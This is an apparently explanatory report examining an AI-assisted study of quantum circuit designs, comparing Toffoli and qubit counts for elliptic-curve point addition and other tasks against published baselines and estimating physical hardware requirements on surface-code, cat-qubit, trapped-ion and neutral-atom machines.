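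Which circuit to use depends on the size of the machine. On a machine with 900 logical qubits, only Luo and colleagues' circuit fits. With 1,000, Claude's also fits, and it needs a seventeenth as many Toffoli gates as Luo and colleagues'. With 1,500, Schrottenloher's fits too, and it needs fewer than half as many Toffoli gates as Claude's.

There are other designs in between. Luo and colleagues list the following for complete attacks on a 256-bit key, with the Toffoli counts written here as ordinary numbers:

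| Design | Qubits | Toffolis for the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 835 | 1.98 billion |
| Chevignard and others | 1,098 | 295 billion |
| Babbush and others, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 80.9 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 72.4 million |
| Babbush and others, fewer gates | 1,425 | 64.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 57.6 million |

The table has a large gap between 1,175 and 835 qubits, across which the number of Toffolis rises 24-fold. Chevignard's design falls inside the gap, but Luo and colleagues' design uses both fewer qubits and fewer Toffolis. Claude's circuit provides a better option in this range. For a machine with between 935 and about 1,170 logical qubits, Luo and colleagues' design was the best of these alternatives, so it is fair to describe the improvement as a 17-fold reduction in Toffolis.

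Schrottenloher's 1,192-qubit version, which needs a larger machine, takes roughly 2.4 million Toffolis per addition, judging by the ratio of his two totals. Multiplying its qubits by its Toffolis gives about 2.9 billion, which is also lower than Claude's figure. The headline of Antipov's article presents the result as a 17-fold cut in the resources needed to break cryptography. That is wrong as a general statement, because designs with fewer Toffolis than Claude's already existed.

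The ranking also depends on how much weight qubits get. Multiplying the Toffoli count by the square of the qubit count gives 3.50 trillion for Claude's circuit, 12% lower than the 3.97 trillion for Schrottenloher's larger one.

林 reports that the study's documentation for this task lists several designs with different trade-offs, so it doesn't name a single baseline or an overall factor of improvement. That seems the right way to present the results.

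### Seven tasks or eight?

Anthropic writes in its summary that Claude, given specifications for eight circuits, "found designs that improve on the best published circuits", and mentions no exception. Křelina's range of gains also covers eight tasks. But Gu and colleagues claim lower Toffoli and qubit counts in seven tasks, and describe the eighth as a better trade-off. Crichigno and Flammia also give the number as seven in their summary of the study.

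These statements can all be true, because "improve" can mean different things. In seven tasks, Claude's circuit is better on both measures. In the eighth, whether it is an improvement depends on the comparison. It has a much lower combined cost than Luo and colleagues' design but uses more qubits, and it uses fewer qubits than Schrottenloher's but has a higher combined cost.

The phrase "best published" is ambiguous because the best circuit for elliptic-curve arithmetic depends on the size of the machine. The preprint's wording is more precise. For a reader who wants one number, seven of eight is the figure to use.

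### How strong were the older circuits?

Gains are easier to find where few people have looked. Researchers have been designing circuits for elliptic-curve attacks since at least 2003, and more than 100 people took part in the ECDSA.Fail competition on point addition alone. Claude found a new point on the frontier for this problem, but not a circuit that beats every other on both counts. DQI dates only from 2024, so its decoders have had much less attention.

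The first published circuit for a task is often meant mainly to show that the task is possible. A design with 190,000 qubits probably had a lot of waste, and a 79-fold reduction is hard to imagine in a circuit that several groups had already optimized. The reduction is just as useful to someone who needs the decoder, but it is weaker evidence of how Claude compares with human experts than a smaller gain on a heavily optimized circuit would be.

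The size of the gain also depends on the age of the baseline. Luo and colleagues' list of earlier formulas shows how quickly qubit counts for point addition have fallen. For 256 bits, a 2017 design needs about 2,320 qubits and a 2020 design about 2,130. Luo and colleagues' earlier preprint had a leading term of 5n, or 1,280 qubits, which they later reduced to 3n. Claude's circuit uses 60% fewer qubits than the 2017 design but 12% more than the newest one.

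Li and colleagues' work on RSA shows the same effect for combined cost. Their best circuit by this measure has 2,433 qubits and 0.978 billion Toffolis, for a product of 2.38 trillion. The gain depends on which circuit they compare it with:

| Comparison circuit | Qubits | Combined cost, trillions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney's version with the fewest qubits | 1,323 | 14.50 | 6.1-fold |
| Gidney's published version | 1,435 | 9.17 | 3.9-fold |
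| Gidney's version with the lowest product | 1,691 | 7.96 | 3.3-fold |
| A 2026 factoring circuit by Sharma and Lau | 1,806 | 4.60 | 1.9-fold |

Li and colleagues report the 3.3-fold gain, as a 70.1% reduction, so they compared their work with the strongest of Gidney's versions rather than the one he published. They also include Sharma and Lau's concurrent design. Even more usefully, they compare entire frontiers. Across the range of qubit counts that Gidney's versions cover, they have a circuit that beats each of his. This holds however one weighs qubits against Toffolis. A similar comparison would be the best way to present Claude's family of point-addition circuits.

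### Copied counts and recounted ones

The study's evaluator counts the gates in Claude's circuits directly. An older paper may give only a formula, and copying its result into a comparison can introduce errors. Li and colleagues avoided this by simulating Gidney's circuits under the same rules as their own, which revealed 36 ancillas that his formula had left out.

Babbush and colleagues at Google kept their circuits secret, so anyone comparing against them has to use the published totals. According to Luo and colleagues, Schrottenloher's architecture is explicit and reproducible, so someone could run it through the same counter as Claude's circuits. Luo and colleagues describe their own circuit in full and generated parts of it in software, but their 1,051n² formula is an upper bound. If the circuit uses fewer Toffolis than that, the 17-fold figure is somewhat too high.

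Differences in counting rules usually change a count by a few percent, which hardly matters next to a factor of 17 but matters more for the 36% gap between Claude's circuit and Schrottenloher's. That comparison also depends on both circuits doing the same job. Selecting the second point in superposition, as an efficient attack requires, added 30% to the Toffoli count of the best ECDSA.Fail circuit. If only one of two circuits includes that selection, the mismatch could be nearly as large as the gap between them.

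Confusing T gates with Toffolis would be more serious. It could change a gain by a factor of two or four, enough to erase the smallest reported gains but not the largest.

### Exact circuits against ones that may fail

Luo and colleagues' circuit is exact, meaning it correctly inverts every nonzero input. Claude's may fail on a few inputs, so a direct comparison favors Claude's circuit.

Proos and Zalka had claimed that 4.5n steps would be enough for their version of the Euclidean algorithm, which is 1,152 steps for 256 bits. Luo and colleagues found that this limit was wrong and proved a new one:

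4⌈cn⌉ steps, where c = 3 / log₂(2 + √3) ≈ 1.579

The brackets mean rounding up, so a 256-bit number takes up to 4 × 405 = 1,620 steps. The exact circuit has to include all of them. Its shared registers must also never run out of room, whereas Proos and Zalka accepted errors on a few unusual inputs.

Claude's circuit gains little from being allowed to fail. Even if restoring the omitted rounds of divsteps raised the entire Toffoli count by 11%, to about 4.4 million, Luo and colleagues' count of 70 million would still be about 16 times as high.

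It could matter more for the Reed-Solomon decoder, where planning for the worst case would take hundreds of qubits instead of 19. If the older circuit had to handle the worst case, some of the reduction in qubits comes from the looser requirement, which would have reduced the old algorithm's count too. Building Claude's decoder with worst-case storage, or holding the old decoder to the same looser requirement, would show how much of the gain comes from Berlekamp-Massey.

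## What would it take to run one of these circuits?

None of Claude's eight circuits has run on a quantum computer. 林 describes the results as circuit designs and resource estimates. Gu and colleagues write that testing a general quantum circuit directly can require "fully operational large-scale quantum processors", and no such machine existed in late 2026.

Converting the point-addition circuit's 935 logical qubits into physical ones takes several steps, and each depends on assumptions about the hardware.

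The surface code on superconducting qubits is a good starting point because researchers have simulated it thoroughly. *A Denser Planar Surface Code* (Low, Huggins and colleagues at Google, 2026) assumes that one physical gate in a thousand fails, that a round of error correction takes one microsecond, and that the reaction time is 10 microseconds. The reaction time is how long the machine takes to measure a qubit, interpret the result and act on it.

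### How rarely a logical qubit can fail

The circuit has 4,006,673 Toffoli gates. If it performs them one at a time, and all 935 logical qubits have to survive each step, there are about 3.75 billion qubit-steps in which something can go wrong. To keep the chance of failure for the whole run at 10%, the error rate per qubit-step can be at most

0.1 / 3.75 billion ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹

or about three errors per 100 billion qubit-steps. This is a little too strict, since the circuit doesn't use all 935 qubits all the time and some errors would do no harm. On the other hand, an attack on an elliptic-curve key takes about 28 point additions. Keeping the whole attack to a 10% chance of failure allows only about one error per trillion.

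No physical qubit comes near that. According to *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, a machine without error correction can execute thousands of operations, while Shor's algorithm needs billions.

Even much smaller circuits need error correction. Reeves, Sopkin and Searles (2026), in *The Cost of a Real Grover Oracle*, designed a quantum search for the number, or seed, that generates a Minecraft world. Their circuit for checking candidate seeds has 275 qubits and 48,896 CNOT gates. If one CNOT gate in a thousand fails, a single pass would contain about 49 errors, and a full search would need many passes. They ran only reduced versions on real machines, and checked the structure of the full-size circuit without running it.

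### From the error rate to physical qubits

For the surface code, Low and colleagues fit a formula to their simulations of lattice surgery, the standard way to make logical qubits interact by joining and separating their patches. With code distance d, the error rate per logical qubit per round is about

3.5⁻ᵈ / 30

so raising the distance by two cuts the error rate about 12-fold. A patch in their layout takes 2d² physical qubits, half of them for data and half for the measurements that detect errors.

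The next thing to settle is how many rounds a Toffoli takes. Gidney and Fowler's factory delivers one magic state every 5.5d rounds, so a machine with one such factory performs a Toffoli every 5.5d rounds. The expected number of logical errors in the whole run is then

935 × 4,006,673 × 5.5d × 3.5⁻ᵈ / 30

| Code distance | Expected logical errors | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Physical qubits for 935 logical qubits |
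|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 6.6 | 578 | 540,000 |
| 19 | 0.60 | 722 | 675,000 |
| 21 | 0.054 | 882 | 825,000 |
| 23 | 0.005 | 1,058 | 989,000 |

At distance 17, the run would almost certainly fail. Distance 21 lowers the chance of failure to about 5% and requires 882 physical qubits for each logical qubit.

Longer calculations need little additional protection, because the error rate falls exponentially with distance while the size of a patch grows only with the square of the distance. A distance of 24 is enough for all 28 point additions, which makes each patch about 31% larger.

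### Factories, paths and decoding

These 825,000 physical qubits only hold the data. The factory takes up the area of 72 patches, which adds about 64,000 qubits. One factory is reliable enough for this circuit. It makes about ten billion magic states for every bad one, so the chance of a bad one among four million is about 0.04%.

Routing takes additional space, because patches that aren't neighbors need free paths between them and two operations can't use the same path at once. If these paths take half as much space as the data, they add 412,000 physical qubits, bringing the total to about 1.3 million. The 50% is only an illustration, since the right amount depends on which qubits have to interact and how much delay is acceptable.

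Routing also affects small experiments on today's hardware. Reeves and colleagues compared two designs for their search, one specialized for constants known in advance. The specialized design raised the probability of the right answer more than the other did on both IBM and Quantinuum machines, but on IBM's processors the size of its advantage depended heavily on how the software routed the circuit.

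The 1.3 million figure also depends on every physical qubit working. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that the same is true of Gidney's estimate for breaking RSA with under a million qubits, and that recent results on IBM hardware show how defective qubits affect a real machine. If 1% of the qubits were defective, a patch of 882 would contain about nine on average. The error correction would have to work around them, which would weaken the patch unless it were larger.

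Meanwhile a classical computer has to decode the measurements as fast as they arrive. A patch of distance 21 produces 440 measurement results per round, so 935 patches produce about 411,000 every microsecond. Suppose decoding each one-microsecond round takes 1.1 microseconds, and each Toffoli has to wait until everything before it is decoded. While the machine waits, it keeps correcting errors and producing more data, so each wait is 1.1 times as long as the one before. After 100 of the circuit's four million Toffolis, the wait is nearly 14,000 times as long as it was at the start.

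Three of the four people behind the Claude study, Gu, Yelin and Lukin, have also worked on this problem. They helped write a 2025 paper on neural decoders, which use a neural network to work out the likely errors.

### How long the run would take

If the decoder keeps up, the run time depends on how fast the factory can make magic states. At distance 21, the factory takes 115.5 rounds, or 115.5 microseconds, to make one, so four million Toffolis take about 7.7 minutes. All 28 point additions, at distance 24, take about 4.1 hours.

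More factories would make the run faster, but if each Toffoli depends on the one before, the run would still take at least 40 seconds, because the machine has to wait at least one reaction time per Toffoli. Reaching that limit would require 12 factories, which would take up almost as much space as the data. Some Toffolis can probably run in parallel, which would lower the 40-second limit, but clearing ancillas by measurement adds more waiting.

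The choice of hardware affects the running time even more. Rounds of error correction on trapped ions and neutral atoms have typically taken about a millisecond rather than a microsecond. At that pace, one point addition on the same schedule would take more than five days, so designers for those platforms look for ways to do more in each round.

### Why fewer logical qubits can mean a larger machine

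The same conversion gives a different view of the three circuits for point addition:

| Design | Logical qubits | Code distance needed | Physical qubits for the data | Run time with one factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 835 | 23 | 883,000 | 2.4 hours |
| Claude | 935 | 21 | 825,000 | 7.7 minutes |
| Schrottenloher | 1,446 | 21 | 1.28 million | 3.7 minutes |

Luo and colleagues' circuit has the fewest logical qubits but needs more physical qubits than Claude's. It has 17 times as many Toffolis, so its qubits have to survive for much longer, which takes larger patches. These add more physical qubits than the circuit saves by having 100 fewer logical qubits. Claude's circuit still needs fewer physical qubits if the allowed chance of failure is 1% or 30% instead of 10%.

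This is a stronger case for Claude's circuit than the logical counts alone. A limit on logical qubits, such as 900, assumes that a logical qubit is the same size in every circuit. A real machine has a limited number of physical qubits, and someone running a shorter circuit can divide them into more logical qubits.

The difference between the two is only about 7%, though, and it depends on storing every logical qubit in an ordinary surface-code patch. Storing idle qubits more densely could reverse their order.

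### How this compares with current machines

Anthropic says today's quantum computers have hundreds to thousands of physical qubits. This example needs 1.3 million, a few hundred times as many as even a machine with several thousand.

Quantinuum has reported the best logical error rate. According to Křelina, its trapped-ion machine Helios reached a logical fidelity of 99.9995% in October 2026, or five uncorrected errors per million operations. That was ten times better than the company's result from the month before and, Quantinuum says, more than 100 times better than the best published result on superconducting processors.

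Křelina doesn't specify which operations this error rate covers or how many logical qubits took part. A memory test, a two-qubit gate and a Toffoli can have very different error rates, and a rate measured on one or two logical qubits may not hold for hundreds working together. If the rate did apply to every qubit-step of the point-addition circuit, the run would have about 19,000 errors, and the rate would have to fall by a factor of nearly 190,000 to meet the 10% target.

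Error correction improves quickly with code distance. Quantinuum found that each increase in distance reduced the remaining errors about 12-fold. At that rate, five more increases would reduce them by a factor of about 250,000, which is enough. Low and colleagues' estimate assumes about the same 12-fold reduction for what they regard as middle- to far-term hardware, so by this measure Helios already suppresses errors about as well as the estimate requires, at least at the small distances it can reach.

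It is too small to run one of these circuits. Quantinuum used a color code, a relative of the surface code. In the usual version, each logical qubit takes (3d² + 1) / 4 data qubits, where d is the code distance. Going from distance 5 to distance 15, for instance, would raise that number from 19 to 169. At distance 15, 935 logical qubits would take about 158,000 data qubits, not counting the qubits needed for measurement, magic states or routing.

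Helios can already run small error-corrected algorithms. Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran versions of QAOA and HHL on it and on an older machine, H2 (Perlin, He and colleagues, 2026, *Fault-Tolerant Execution of Error-Corrected Quantum Algorithms*). They encoded each logical qubit in the Steane code, the smallest color code, which uses seven data qubits and can correct any single error. The largest QAOA run used 97 physical qubits, 84 of them as data qubits for its 12 logical qubits.

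They applied HHL to the Poisson equation, a standard equation in physics. Claude's eight tasks include a step of HHL, so hardware can already run a very small version of one application of Claude's circuits. A useful version is still far off. Storing 935 logical qubits in the Steane code would take 6,545 data qubits, and the code would protect them far too weakly to run millions of Toffoli gates.

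Křelina describes an experiment in which researchers from Rutgers University, IBM and elsewhere controlled up to 100 qubits on IBM's 156-qubit Heron processor. They repeatedly measured and reset the qubits and acted on the results during the run, using nearly 5,000 two-qubit operations and nearly 5,000 measurements and resets. A circuit that clears its ancillas by measurement relies on this kind of feedback, but it would need perhaps a thousand times as many rounds, on error-corrected qubits.

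Aquila, the 256-qubit neutral-atom machine QuEra offers, has fewer physical qubits than the point-addition circuit has logical ones. It is also analog, meaning it controls all its atoms together instead of executing a list of gates, so it couldn't run even a smaller version of Claude's circuit.

### When the Toffoli count is a poor guide

The conversion so far treats every logical qubit alike, and fewer logical qubits usually mean a smaller machine. Low and colleagues show how much can change when designers optimize the physical machine directly.

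Their main example is FeMoco, the part of an enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Chemists would like to calculate its lowest energy accurately. The group's earlier design, which minimized the number of Toffoli gates, needed about 169,000 physical qubits to store the molecule's state in 108 logical qubits at code distance 27. It needed about three million more, roughly 95% of the total, to carry out the calculation.

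The new designs assume the same hardware:

| Design for FeMoco | Physical qubits | Run time | Volume, millions of qubit-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, fewest Toffolis | 3.2 million | 3 hours | 8.6 |
| New, fewest qubits | 89,000 | under a month | 60 |
| New, in between | 200,000 | under a day | 4.5 |
| New, smallest volume | 1.1 million | 1.1 hours | 1.3 |
| New, fastest | 2.0 million | 48 minutes | 1.6 |

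Low and colleagues report a 36-fold reduction in space and a 6.6-fold reduction in space-time volume, but for different designs. The design with 89,000 qubits is 36 times smaller than the old one, but it runs for so long that its space-time volume is about seven times larger. The 6.6-fold reduction comes from the design with 1.1 million qubits, which is still about a third of the old size. The design with 200,000 qubits comes close to a fair compromise, as it is 16 times smaller than the old one and has about half the space-time volume.

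Much of the saving comes from storage. Low and colleagues place logical qubits at defects inside one large patch instead of giving each its own patch, so three fit into the space of two. Packing many of these together raises the density to about twice that of ordinary patches. They then add an error-detecting code across each column of logical qubits, so every qubit in the column can use a smaller code distance. The combined layout holds up to 4.5 times as many logical qubits as ordinary patches in the same space.

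These qubits are slow to reach, though, because the machine has to move a qubit out of "cold storage" and into an ordinary patch before it can do much with it. The new designs therefore arrange the calculation to use the stored qubits as rarely as possible. Low and colleagues also shrank the control logic for lookup tables about tenfold, which matters most for the smallest machine.

Gu and colleagues' combined score would capture some of this, because it penalizes a circuit that saves Toffolis by using a lot of working space. But it doesn't distinguish idle qubits from busy ones. If two thirds of the 935 qubits in the point-addition circuit could wait in cold storage at the best density, the data would take about 397,000 physical qubits instead of 825,000. A circuit with the same counts that kept all its qubits busy would get the same score but no such reduction.

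It is uncertain whether Claude's circuit could use cold storage that well. An addition works through two whole numbers from one end to the other, so it uses most of its qubits within a short time. Finding out would require mapping when the circuit uses each qubit, which is possible because the circuits are public.

### How far the choice of machine moves the answer

Changing the type of physical qubit has a larger effect than any of these steps. Alice & Bob's *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take 22,593 physical qubits, about 40 times fewer than Gidney's estimate. It builds on his circuit and uses a similar number of logical qubits, so most of the difference comes from the hardware it assumes.

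A cat qubit stores information in an oscillating electromagnetic field, as a superposition of two oscillations with opposite phases. Like any qubit, it can suffer bit flips, which exchange 0 and 1, and phase flips, which change the sign between them. Adding photons to the field makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while phase flips increase only in proportion to the number of photons. With enough photons, error correction only has to deal with phase flips. A line of cat qubits is then enough to protect each logical qubit, instead of the square grid that the surface code needs. Denser codes can further reduce the number of physical qubits.

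Everything depends on bit flips being that rare. The main estimate assumes none at all during the calculation, which in practice means that a qubit would have to last about 100 years between bit flips. The longest times that anyone has measured are far shorter than even two months. The researchers also worked out what happens under other assumptions:

| Assumptions for RSA-2048 | Cat qubits | Run time |
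|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Phase flips twice as common | 25,673 | 3.63 days |
| A bit flip about once an hour | about 45,000 | at least 3.14 days |
| Simpler error-correcting code | 49,649 | 2.67 days |
| More qubits, for speed | 610,530 | 1.25 hours |

Allowing a bit flip every hour instead of every century only doubles the number of qubits, which is reassuring because the hourly target is much easier to meet. A single run takes 7.84 hours and usually fails to find the factors, so the run time estimate allows for an average of 9.6 runs. A count for one circuit leaves out these repeats.

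The paper doesn't cover Claude's circuit, but its three worked examples allow a rough guess:

| Problem | Logical qubits | Toffolis per run | Cat qubits | Cat qubits per logical qubit | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | 1,433 | 759 million | 22,593 | 16 | 7.84 hours |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | 1,462 | 58 million | 29,588 | 20 | 60 minutes |
| 512-bit discrete logarithm | 208 | 4.8 million | 6,656 | 32 | 2.5 minutes |

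At 16 to 32 cat qubits per logical qubit, the 935 logical qubits for point addition would need about 15,000 to 30,000 cat qubits. At the speeds in the table, four million Toffolis would take two to four minutes. If cat qubits work as hoped, the same circuit could need 40 to 90 times fewer physical qubits than the 1.3 million in the surface-code example.

The ratio varies too much to give more than a guess. The attack on the elliptic curve uses a thirteenth as many Toffolis as the one on RSA and almost the same number of logical qubits, yet its estimate is 31% higher. This is partly because the researchers laid out only the RSA attack in full. They reused its components for the elliptic curve and describe the result as an upper bound. They also warn that multiplying logical qubits by an average ratio ignores the effects of routing.

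The hardware can also change which gates a circuit should minimize. Gidney designed his adder for the surface code, where Hadamard gates take few resources. They take many on cat qubits, so the Alice & Bob team had to rebuild the adder around different operations. A circuit that minimizes Toffolis without counting Hadamards could lose some of its advantage on a cat-qubit machine.

The discrete-logarithm problem in the table is a proposed milestone. Ordinary computers can already solve it, so anyone could check the answer, but the quantum version uses all the components of the attack on RSA. Its circuit has slightly more Toffolis than Claude's point-addition circuit and less than a quarter of the logical qubits. A machine that reached this milestone could therefore run enough Toffolis for point addition, but would have too few logical qubits.

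Estimates for a complete attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve vary just as widely between types of hardware:

| Hardware | Physical qubits | Run time | Volume, millions of qubit-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat qubits, older estimate | 126,133 | 9 hours | 1.1 |
| Cat qubits, 2026 | 29,588 | about 1 hour | 0.03 |
| Trapped ions, 2026 | 20,000 | 26 days | 12.5 |

The trapped-ion figures come from a September 2026 paper by Roetteler and others, which the current version of *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (2025) cites. The trapped-ion machine has the fewest qubits in the table, but its volume is about 400 times that of the newer cat-qubit design.

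The estimate for neutral atoms is even lower. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) describes a design that uses a dense memory code for storage and surface-code patches to supply the magic states. Ten thousand atoms is about 40 times as many as Aquila has, and the machine would also have to correct errors and run gates throughout the calculation.

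## Which claims does the lack of a hardware run weaken?

Accounts of Claude's circuits tend to run four claims together:

1. Each circuit computes the function it is supposed to compute.
2. It uses fewer Toffolis and fewer logical qubits than the older circuit.
3. It would need less hardware or less time on a real quantum computer.
4. Useful quantum computers could arrive sooner as a result.

A hardware run would add little to the claims about correctness, which simulation and proof address, or to the gate and qubit totals, which can be counted directly. Nobody has tested whether the circuits would use fewer resources on a real machine, and whether they bring useful quantum computers closer also depends on much besides the circuits.

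### A quantum computer is a poor test of correctness

Repeating the evaluator's 100,000 tests of the 935-qubit point-addition circuit on the surface-code machine from the earlier example would take almost a year and a half, at 7.7 minutes per run. Each run would have about a 5% chance of failing because of noise, so noise would spoil about 5,000 tests, while the rules allow the circuit only 20 failures. The tester could rerun the suspicious inputs, since a design fault recurs and noise usually doesn't, but measuring the output still wouldn't reveal a wrong sign.

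An ordinary computer does this job better. If the circuit has 50 million instructions, Khattar and colleagues' simulator could run the same number of tests in about a minute and a half, with no noise and access to every bit and sign.

A small experiment shows the difference between testing a circuit and testing a machine. *On Multi-Constrained Path Finding utilizing Grover Search and Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2026) applies DQI, the optimization algorithm that Claude's Reed-Solomon decoder is for, to choosing a path under several constraints. The researchers wrote two small circuits and put the gate lists through 35 checks, all of which they passed. A second program, which shared no code with the first, reproduced the ideal results almost exactly and confirmed that the unmeasured qubits return to zero. The researchers also ran both circuits on IBM processors:

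| Qubits | CNOTs | Toffolis | Result on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 3 | The expected pattern survives |
| 11 | 36 | 9 | Most of the pattern is lost |

The 11-qubit circuit is just as correct as the smaller one, but someone who had only the hardware results might have concluded that it was wrong.

A full-size run would add some evidence about physics. The argument that a circuit that works on single strings also works on superpositions assumes that quantum mechanics stays linear for 935 logical qubits working together, and no experiment has tested this at that scale. Few physicists expect linearity to fail there, and if it did, that would cast doubt on every other quantum algorithm too.

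### Counts do need correcting, but not by a machine

Published counts have contained mistakes, such as the ancillas missing from Gidney's RSA formula and Proos and Zalka's step limit, which was too low.

A chemistry example is more complicated. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation*, by Lizhong Fu and Honghui Shang of the University of Science and Technology of China, examines a method for calculating molecular energies published by Low and others. Much of the method's computation consists of Givens rotations, which mix two of a molecule's orbitals by an adjustable angle. The totals and released code from the paper by Low and others count two Toffolis per rotation for each bit of the angle's precision, but an equation, a table and a passage in its appendices count only one.

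Fu and Shang argue that the version with fewer Toffolis performs only half of the rotation, so the published totals used the right rule. A reader who relied on the equation would get 10,129 Toffolis for one step of a large calculation that takes 14,629. Fu and Shang also found that the totals are slightly too high, because simpler adders are enough. For one molecule, this lowers the count per step by about 8%, from 3,924 to 3,620, if they have read the paper's angle conventions correctly.

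People found all of these mistakes by simulating circuits, redoing proofs or comparing formulas. Hardware couldn't have helped, because the circuits are far too large to run.

### What a small run could show

The lack of a hardware run weakens the claim that Claude's circuits would use fewer resources on a real machine, because counts alone can't settle it. Seven of the eight circuits have fewer Toffolis and fewer logical qubits, so a saving is likely on most machine designs. Its size would depend on factors the counts leave out, such as routing and measurement delays.

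The choice of hardware can matter more than the circuit. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that the energy calculation for the 54-orbital model of FeMoco, an enzyme component, would take 6,808 cat qubits and 23.6 hours. A surface-code design that also takes about a day would need an estimated 200,000 physical qubits. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* describes work, apparently by Gu and colleagues, that optimizes circuits for Toffoli and qubit counts and leaves fault tolerance for later.

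A smaller version of one of Claude's circuits might fit on today's hardware, but on qubits without error correction it would test the wrong costs. There, a Toffoli takes about six CNOTs and some single-qubit gates. On the surface code it takes as many resources as about 66 CNOTs. Suppose one circuit has 10 Toffolis and 500 CNOTs, and another has 20 Toffolis and 100 CNOTs:

| Machine | 10 Toffolis, 500 CNOTs | 20 Toffolis, 100 CNOTs |
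|---|---|---|
| No error correction (1 Toffoli = 6 CNOTs) | 560 | 220 |
| Surface code (1 Toffoli = 66 CNOTs) | 1,160 | 1,420 |

The circuit with fewer Toffolis loses on today's machine and wins on the one it was meant for.

A run on a few error-corrected qubits would be more informative. It could show how quickly errors build up in idle qubits, how many operations the software adds to bring distant qubits together, and how long the machine takes to measure an ancilla, interpret the result and apply the correction. The point-addition circuit has millions of Toffolis, so if this measurement and correction took ten times as long as expected, the estimated running time could be much too low. Running the old and new circuits for the same task on the same machine would also test directly whether the new one needs fewer resources, at least at that size.

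A small hardware run would reveal much less about the full-size circuit. Claude's first rules for recovering lost steps in modular inversion worked on small examples but failed in general, so they would have passed such a run. The shortcut of stopping after 533 rounds can't be tested on three-bit numbers either, because it relies on hard inputs being extremely rare. A machine with a dozen logical qubits also has smaller patches, shorter paths between them and far fewer measurements to decode, so scaling its resource use up to 935 qubits would miss whatever gets worse with size.

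Another common test runs a circuit forwards and then backwards and checks whether the qubits return to where they started. This measures noise well, but it can't detect whether the circuit computes the wrong function, because running any circuit backwards perfectly undoes it.

Some circuits designed by AI have already run on quantum computers. Researchers from Quantinuum, NVIDIA and Pfizer trained a system to generate circuits that prepare the quantum state of a molecule, and ran some of them on commercial hardware, according to The Quantum Insider's *Researchers* (2026). They demonstrated the method on imipramine, an antidepressant. A hardware run is well worth having when an existing machine can run the circuit unchanged, but Claude's circuits are for machines that don't exist yet.

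### How earlier estimates have changed

By Anthropic's account, the estimated number of Toffoli gates needed for the FeMoco calculation has fallen from about 50 trillion in 2017 to about 340 million now. That is a factor of about 147,000, equivalent to halving about every six months.

The standard algorithm for this calculation, quantum phase estimation, repeats the same step many times, so its Toffoli count is the number of steps multiplied by the Toffolis in each. For a larger, 76-orbital model of FeMoco, the lowest published total that Fu and Shang know of is about a billion Toffolis, or roughly 68,000 steps of 14,629 each. The number of steps depends on how one writes down the forces between the electrons. The design behind that total combines several mathematical techniques to reduce the number of steps, and none of this required a quantum computer.

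Such histories can also easily mislead if they mix estimates for the two models. Anthropic's 340 million is presumably for the smaller one, so comparing it with an estimate for the 76-orbital model would show a threefold difference that comes mostly from the choice of problem.

The history of RSA-2048 mixes improvements in circuits with improvements in error correction. Li and colleagues trace it from the 2019 design by Gidney and Ekerå:

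| Design | Logical qubits | Toffolis | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | about 6,200 | 2.7 billion | 20 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | 1,435 | 6.4 billion | under 1 million |

The number of physical qubits fell at least 20-fold, although the Toffoli count more than doubled. Logical qubits fell by a factor of 4.3, mainly because Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way to replace arithmetic on one huge number with arithmetic on thousands of small primes. The remaining factor of about 4.6 comes from needing fewer physical qubits for each logical one, which Gidney achieved with a newer method for making magic states and a denser way of storing qubits.

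The 2026 estimate for cat qubits isn't the next point on the same curve, because it assumes different hardware.

The logical estimates are upper limits, so these falls don't mean that the earlier ones were wrong. A complete, correct circuit with 2.7 billion Toffolis proves that 2.7 billion are enough, even if a later circuit uses fewer. Corrections to the estimates have also been far smaller than the improvements. Adding the ancillas missing from Gidney's estimate changed his qubit count by less than 3%.

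Physical estimates have no such guarantee, since they depend on how real qubits will behave. If errors strike many qubits at once, or too many qubits are defective, the true number could be higher than the published one. No one has yet checked an estimate for RSA-2048 or FeMoco by running the circuit on hardware. A commenter on complexity theorist Scott Aaronson's blog post *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* points out that no quantum computer has reliably factored a number larger than 21 with Shor's algorithm. The long record of falling estimates is therefore good evidence that designers keep finding better circuits, but it doesn't yet show how well the physical estimates predict what a real machine will need.

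### Could useful quantum computers arrive sooner?

Anthropic writes that the improvements "substantially reduce the quantum resources that useful applications require" and concludes that practical machines could arrive sooner. But the study measured components, which are only part of an application.

Computer designers use Amdahl's law for this problem. If the improved part accounts for a share p of an application's Toffolis and now needs s times fewer, the whole application improves by a factor of

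1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the Toffolis in the improved part | Part improves 4-fold | Part improves 12-fold | Part becomes free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 10.8 | 100 |

If the part accounts for half of the Toffolis, improving it can at most halve the total. Attacks on elliptic-curve keys, unlike other applications, are near the bottom of the table because they consist almost entirely of point additions.

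Fu and Shang give the example of Fe₂S₂, a cluster of two iron and two sulfur atoms. One step of the calculation has 76 rotations of 30 Toffolis each, which is 2,280 of its 3,924 Toffolis, or 58%. Their best circuit needs 25 Toffolis per rotation, a sixth fewer, which cuts the step's total by just under 10%. Even if the rotations needed no Toffolis, the total would fall only by a factor of 2.4.

Qubits are different because a machine needs only enough for the step that uses the most. If the rest of an algorithm that uses the decoder for Hermitian codes needs 10,000 qubits, replacing the old 190,000-qubit decoder with Claude's makes the machine 19 times smaller, even though the decoder itself is 79 times smaller. If another step already needed at least 190,000 qubits, the new decoder wouldn't make the machine any smaller.

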